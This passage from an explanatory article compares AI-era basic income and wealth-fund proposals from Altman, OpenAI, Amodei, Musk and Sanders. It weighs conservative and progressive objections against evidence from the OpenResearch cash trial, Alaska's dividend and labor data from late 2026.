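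Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can hide profits or move them abroad, and because people who own shares want companies to do well. A firm with a million shares would issue 25,000 new ones, so it wouldn't need any cash, and its existing owners would own a slightly smaller part of it. He admitted firms might respond by staying private or by paying money out to shareholders instead of investing it. Another difficulty is that people who need their payout for rent will sell their shares, mostly to people who are already well off, so the levy has to continue forever to keep ownership widely spread.

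In 2024 Sam Altman suggested "universal basic compute", compute being the processing power that AI runs on. Business Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* reports that everyone would get "a slice of GPT-7's compute" to use, resell or donate, GPT-7 being a future OpenAI model. But people can't pay rent with compute, so a person without wages would have to sell most of it, and its price might be low. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman expects companies to sell intelligence like water or electricity. If intelligence becomes as cheap as those, a slice of compute will be worth about as much as a free electricity allowance.

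In a July 2025 podcast interview with the comedian Theo Von, Sam Altman said that he "used to be really excited about things like UBI" but now wanted people to have an ownership share in whatever AI creates (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*, 2025). He also disliked the word "basic" and asked for "universal extreme wealth for everybody". In May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to Knight.

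OpenAI had made a more detailed proposal the month before. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) describes a 13-page paper that suggests a four-day week without a pay cut, higher taxes on large capital gains and corporate income, and possibly taxes on automated labor. The paper's main idea is a public wealth fund, which would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI and could pay the returns to every citizen. AI companies would supply part of the initial money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, welcomes the plan but notes that OpenAI doesn't specify how to finance the fund.

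The size of the fund matters most. If it owned 5% of companies worth $50 trillion and paid out 4% of its value each year, every adult would get about $420 a year. To pay everyone $12,000, it would need about $71 trillion, more than the value Altman put on all American companies in 2021. Unlike a fixed check, the dividends would grow if AI companies did, but they would also fall in a stock market crash, perhaps just when people were losing their jobs.

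OpenAI's more practical idea is to raise unemployment benefits and wage insurance automatically, without a new vote in Congress, when measures of displacement by AI pass a preset level. These benefits would fall again once conditions improved. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls all these ideas "early and exploratory". The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has since committed $250 million to work on AI's economic effects. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, by Siddarth and Zaremba, lists wealth funds, access to compute and tax rates that adjust to job losses among the options to study.

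### Amodei's "if"

Amodei treats a basic income as a last resort. He calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous", and he wants governments to start by measuring it properly and slowing it down. They could give tax breaks to employers who avoid layoffs, pay for training, and offer wage insurance, which makes up the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. A bookkeeper who went from a $60,000 job to a $42,000 one would get $18,000 a year, but she would get nothing from this scheme if she found no job.

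Amodei proposes long-term income support only if displacement is large and "permanently drives down the demand for labor". Even then, he writes of supporting "a significant fraction of the labor force", and names UBI as one possible mechanism. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. His essay gives no rates or amounts, and does not mention the 3% token tax that Yang credits to him. If only one country taxed AI companies' profits heavily, some of them might move abroad.

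His company, Anthropic, is more specific. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a page that accompanies the essay, describes responses to three levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance, training grants and incentives to keep workers. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and help people with basic needs. Basic income appears only at "unprecedented" unemployment, alongside public wealth funds and other ways of sharing ownership. Taken literally, "unprecedented" means higher than the Great Depression's roughly 25%. Anthropic adds that governments should also watch wages and the number of people who have stopped looking for work, since the unemployment rate can miss both.

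Amodei's condition is sensible in principle, because a permanent program is a poor remedy for a temporary slump. But nobody can tell during a crisis whether a fall in demand for labor is permanent. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act, while AI changes completely in that time. If lawmakers wait for proof before drafting a basic income, people could go without wages for years. Automatic triggers like OpenAI's would help, though OpenAI proposes them for temporary benefits, not for a UBI.

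The proposals compare as follows:

| | Who gets what | Who pays | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2026 | Federal checks of unknown size, for everyone or for people displaced by AI | No answer so far | Unemployment caused by AI |
| Altman, 2021 | About $13,500 a year in cash and shares for every adult citizen, ten years on | Large companies and landowners | A new law, with full rates after 50% growth |
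| OpenAI, 2026 | Returns from a public wealth fund for every citizen; higher benefits for displaced workers | AI companies in part; perhaps taxes on capital and automated labor | No trigger for the fund; preset displacement levels for the benefits |
| Amodei, 2026 | Wage insurance and job retention first; later income support, possibly a UBI | For the income support, "relevant companies" or people with capital gains | For the income support, a large and permanent fall in demand for labor |

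## What do critics on the right and the left object to, and what does the evidence show?

Critics on the right doubt that machines will leave many people without jobs, and they expect cash payments to discourage work. Many on the left take the forecast of job losses seriously but think a monthly check could shortchange the poorest or leave a few companies in control of the economy.

### Are the jobs really disappearing?

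Oren Cass, a conservative policy analyst, made the case against the forecast in a 2018 article for City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. Higher productivity always lets an employer make the same amount with fewer people, he argues, so jobs disappear only when output grows more slowly than productivity. These are his figures for American factories:

| | Productivity growth per year | Output growth per year | Factory jobs |
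|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–2000 | 3.1% | 3.6% | rose from 14 to 17 million |
| 2000–2016 | 3.3% | 1.1% | fell from 17 to 12 million |

Productivity grew at almost the same rate in both periods, but output growth fell sharply. Cass calculates that factories would have needed 18 million workers by 2016 if output had kept growing at its old rate. He blames imports, regulation and an education system that neglected vocational training.

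Yang's campaign defended its claim about lost factory jobs with a study from Ball State University in Indiana. The study attributed about 13% of the factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2010 to trade and nearly 88% to productivity, according to KPBS (2019). The researchers calculated that factories would have needed 20.9 million workers to produce what they made in 2010 if productivity had stayed at its 2000 level. Factories employed 12.1 million, and the researchers attributed the difference to productivity. Cass points out that the same method would show automation destroying 7 million factory jobs in the 1960s, when factory employment rose.

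Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research center in Michigan, doubts the productivity figures. PolitiFact's *Both trade and automation hurt and helped jobs* reports her view that robots were still fairly rare in American factories and that much of the apparent productivity growth was a statistical quirk. If a factory makes chips that are twice as fast as last year's, statisticians may record a big rise in output even though the factory needs as many workers per chip as before.

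Yang's critics on the left agreed with Cass on this point. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who drew on Houseman's work, blamed bad trade policy when she debated Yang in 2019. *Making Andrew Yang Smarter* (2019), a reply from the left-leaning think tank CEPR, notes that the trade deficit grew from 3% to almost 6% of the economy in the years when the factory jobs disappeared. KPBS cites a University of Maryland study which estimated that robots eliminated about 1.1 million US jobs between 1999 and 2018, and trade with China about twice as many. The loss to robots is serious, but it is little more than a quarter of the four million jobs Yang claimed.

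Cass corrects Yang's history, but his data stop in 2016 and can't show what AI will do. He also relies on estimates that machines could take over parts of most jobs but very few whole ones, which is less reassuring now that AI can carry out long assignments by itself. A review of Yang's book in The American Interest dismissed as far-fetched his prediction that callers would soon be unable to tell a machine from a call-center worker, but AI voices now pass for human on many calls.

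### What the job figures of late 2026 show

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards, so mass displacement has not happened yet. But the rate can miss some displacement, since a laid-off accountant who now drives for Uber counts as employed.

Layoff counts measure AI's effect more directly, but not very well. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, when employers nationwide normally lay off or fire around 1.7 million. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, while others give no reason. The count also leaves out people employers didn't hire because of AI.

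The Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, tried to estimate that missing hiring. In *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), it estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. AI may be one cause, but the decline began only five months after ChatGPT was released, when few companies had reorganized work around it. Many companies had also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and then interest rates rose.

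However, job openings have recently risen in fields where many people expect AI to cut jobs. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that the openings rate reached 4.6% in October, its highest since May 2024, with finance and professional services leading the rise. But employers don't fill every opening, and the hiring rate held steady.

Yang's best-known example was truck drivers, whom he expected to become expendable within five to ten years. The American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby, counted about 3.55 million of them in 2023, roughly the number his campaign had counted. His ten-year limit is 2028, and driverless trucks began carrying commercial freight in Texas only in 2025, so it is too early to say he was wrong about trucking.

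His broader forecast, that a third of American workers would be displaced by around 2030, is further from coming true. That is more than 50 million people, and even if AI caused the entire white-collar gap, it would account for about 3% of them. Congress is slow, which is a good reason to prepare a program early, but that doesn't show that the country needs one now.

### Would people stop working?

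The economist Bryan Caplan expects "a large fall in work effort". In *Andrew Yang’s universal basic income proposal, explained* (Jacobson, 2019), he concedes that people might not quit at once, but argues that those without a job would feel less need to find one. *Andrew Yang’s Dependency Dividend* (Mitchell, 2019) predicts bigger government and more dependency. David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, wrote in June 2025 that the idea of people living on government benefits instead of working was a left-wing fantasy that wouldn't happen.

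The best American evidence comes from the trial that Altman helped fund, run by the research nonprofit OpenResearch. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, revised their results in January 2026. They enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with an average household income of about $29,900. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month and served as the comparison group. Because chance decided who got the larger payment, later differences between the groups are probably its effects:

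| | Comparison group | Effect of the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share employed | 63% | −4.1 percentage points |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 |
| Hours per week, including a partner's | 40.7 | −2.5 |
| Own income per year, without the payments | about $33,500 | −$1,800 |
| Household income per year, without the payments | about $48,200 | −$3,200 |

The employment figure combines surveys, which showed an effect of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to the states, which showed 6.6. Other household income fell by about 28 cents for every dollar of cash, so a $1,000 payment left a household about $720 better off. Caplan was right that the payments would reduce work, but most people kept working. He was also right about people between jobs, whose average spell without work lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8.

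Supporters had hoped that people would use the money to find better jobs, study or start businesses. The Economic Security Project's *New OpenResearch Results Further Prove Guaranteed Income’s Critical Role in Supporting Families* (2024) praised the trial for encouraging entrepreneurship. Recipients did become more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so hardly changed. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no significant rise in degrees. Most of the time people gained by working less went to leisure. Recipients felt better in the first year, but the effect faded, and companion papers from 2025 report the same pattern for mental health. Vivalt and colleagues argue that people's choice to work less shows how much they value free time. That is a fair point, though taxpayers might not want to pay for that free time.

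After the payments stopped, the differences in employment and earnings shrank and were no longer statistically significant, which is some evidence against lasting dependency. In *Design for “The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers”*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues planned to compare the two groups through March 2026, which should give a firmer answer.

Alaska's dividend, unlike the trial, is permanent and universal. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment, though more people worked part-time. One possible reason is that residents spend the money locally, which creates jobs. But few people could afford to quit a job for the dividend, which came to $134 a month in 2019.

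Recent pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly funded by Google, paid about $1,300 a month for a year. In Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), a reporter who followed recipients describes a mother in Santa Cruz attending community college. She used the money to support her toddler, and then her own mother and sister when they moved in. Such stories show how much the cash can matter to a family, but not whether recipients worked more or less than they would have without the money.

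None of this is strong evidence about mass displacement. In the OpenResearch trial, people who wanted work could usually find it, and wages for low-paid workers were rising fast. The $1,000 came on top of a household's other income. A truck driver who loses a $55,000 job and can't find another would have to live on $12,000 a year, and no American trial has tested that. Recipients also knew that the money would end, which gave them a reason to keep their jobs. With a permanent payment they might work less, and a national program would also need taxes that reduce the reward for working. But if employers no longer need many workers, as Musk predicts, it matters much less that some people stop looking for a job, and the conservative objection is weaker than it is in today's economy.

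### Could the poorest end up worse off?

In *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive*, Robert Greenstein, the founder of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, argues that a UBI could move income upward. It would need conservative votes, and conservatives who like the idea generally want it to replace existing programs. That would take money that now goes to the poorest two-fifths of the population and divide it among everyone. Greenstein cites a calculation by Ed Dolan, an economist who favors UBI, that abolishing every means-tested program outside healthcare would pay for only $1,582 per person a year.

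Yang's plan was less drastic, because most of its money would have come from new taxes and nobody had to give up benefits. But some people could still have lost money. A disabled mother of two who gets $770 a month in Supplemental Security Income (SSI) and $380 in food stamps would keep that $1,150 if she had to give up both to receive Yang's $1,000 a month. If she spent $500 a month on taxed goods and shops passed on the whole 10% VAT, she would lose $50 a month, or $600 a year. Her neighbor, who earns $100,000 and buys $40,000 worth of taxed goods a year, would pay $4,000 in VAT and receive $12,000, for a gain of $8,000.

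The example depends on a rule that the campaign never made clear. The Tax Foundation listed SSI among the benefits people would have to give up, but a campaign spokesman said that people could keep it, according to The Hill's *Universal basic income advocates warn Yang’s ‘Freedom Dividend’ would harm low-income Americans*. In that case, the mother would swap only her $380 in food stamps for the $1,000 and be more than $500 a month better off, even after VAT. If she kept her old benefits instead of taking the $1,000, her loss would shrink because the government raises both SSI and food stamps when prices rise. Most states don't do the same for cash welfare.

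Hartley and Garfinkel estimated that Yang's plan would cut overall poverty sharply, to around 7 or 8%, but increase the number of children in deep poverty, below half the poverty line. Children get no dividend, their parents may have to give up benefits to receive one, and the family pays the new taxes on what it buys. The researchers probably overestimated deep poverty among children, because they assumed that families would also have to give up housing aid. Even so, the result is embarrassing for a plan that costs $2.8 trillion a year. They found that a child allowance costing $91 billion would reduce child poverty by more.

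Santens replies in *There is No Policy Proposal by Any 2020 Presidential Candidate More Progressive* that critics look only at the tax and forget the check. He cites the UBI Center's estimate that 86% of people would come out ahead under Yang's plan, and that disposable income in the poorest tenth would more than double. He notes that Yang had suggested an increase to cover the VAT for people who keep their old benefits. He also argues that existing programs miss many of the people they are meant for. By his count, 13 million poor Americans get no federal help at all, and two in five people who qualify for food stamps never apply.

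His point about people who get no help is strong, since a universal payment would reach nearly all of them. The 86% figure is less impressive because Yang's taxes covered less than half the cost of the dividend. If the government had to raise the rest, many of those winners would probably end up worse off.

Santens also gives a reason for not letting people keep their existing benefits on top of the dividend. Suppose a man gets $750 a month in benefits and is offered a job that pays $2,000. If he loses the benefits by taking the job, he gains only $1,250. If he has already swapped them for the dividend, which he keeps when he works, he gains the full $2,000. This is an advantage over the present system, but reducing benefits more gradually as people earn more could also achieve it.

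The Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, would rather expand the Earned Income Tax Credit. Its proposal would give low-income households a maximum credit of $2,900 to $7,500, depending on the number of children (Lipton 2019, *UBI Is The Wrong Way To Fight Poverty*). It would cost about $160 billion a year, roughly a twentieth of Yang's plan. In trials reviewed by Vivalt and colleagues, a similar credit for workers without children raised employment by two to three percentage points in New York. In Atlanta the rise was about one point and could have been chance. Such a credit is much better value than a UBI for low-paid workers today, but people who lose their jobs to AI would get nothing from it until they found other work.

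### Who would own the machines?

Another objection from the left is that a monthly check doesn't change who owns AI. If a few companies earn most of the country's income, they will have the money to influence elections, and voters who depend on the check will have little power to stop a future Congress from cutting it, because they can't go on strike as workers can.

Some critics want the government to offer jobs instead. The economist Steve Fazzari told Jacobson that the American Dream was more about earning a living than receiving a grant, and that a job guarantee might be the better policy. Employing 10 million people at $30,000 each would cost $300 billion a year in wages, far less than a UBI. But officials would have to find useful work for everyone, which would get harder if AI could do most of it.

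Others prefer public services to cash. In 2017 a group at University College London proposed "universal basic services", including free housing, food and transport for people who need them. Free housing can protect tenants from rising rents in a way that cash can't, if the government builds the homes. But services leave people less choice than cash does, and most people would still need some money.

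*‘Make AI work for ordinary people’* (Munis, 2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The bill would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales to hand over half of their stock to a public fund. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects it to pay a 5% dividend, enough to send every American about $1,000 a year, a twelfth of what Yang promised adults.

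Even a $1,000 check is optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable, Munis notes, and large American companies typically pay annual dividends of only a little over 1% of their value. At a 1.2% dividend rate, the check would be about $250. Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't paid for. That is true of the fund, but savers whose pensions hold AI stocks would lose part of their stake.

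The bill deals more with power than with income. A seven-member commission would represent the public's interest in the companies, and Sanders wants it to give Americans a say in how the companies develop AI. But the president would nominate its members, which would give a president who wanted to control the AI industry a new way to do it. Altman told Sanders that he supports public ownership of shares in AI companies but not a 50% stake. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it.

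### Do the executives pay for what they praise?

Santens, who has campaigned for UBI full-time since 2013, complains that AI executives keep calling it necessary while doing almost nothing to bring it about. In April 2026 he launched a public commitment for them to sign. *I Just Launched the AI Pledge for Humanity. Here's Why* asks people with money to put a share of their income or wealth into cash programs and campaigns for UBI. The AI Pledge for Humanity reports more than 1,000 signers, including Yang and Dustin Moskovitz, another co-founder of Facebook. But signing is a weak test of sincerity, because signers choose their own amount and anyone can sign the petition without giving anything.

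Some executives had already paid for research and campaigns. Santens says Altman gave $14 million of his own money to the OpenResearch trial. The University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study* reports that OpenAI contributed $24 million of the almost $40 million that participants received. The $24 million may include Altman's gift. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey gave tens of millions of dollars to pilots and research between 2020 and 2023. Hughes had helped start the Economic Security Project.

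These gifts funded much of what we know about cash payments in the United States, including results that disappointed supporters. But they can't fund a basic income. The $40 million that participants received over three years would cover the Freedom Dividend for less than eight minutes. Santens accepts this limit on private giving and argues that executives who want a basic income should support the taxes to fund it. By that standard, Hughes has a better record than Musk, because Hughes proposed higher taxes on people like himself and Musk hasn't yet named a tax he would support.
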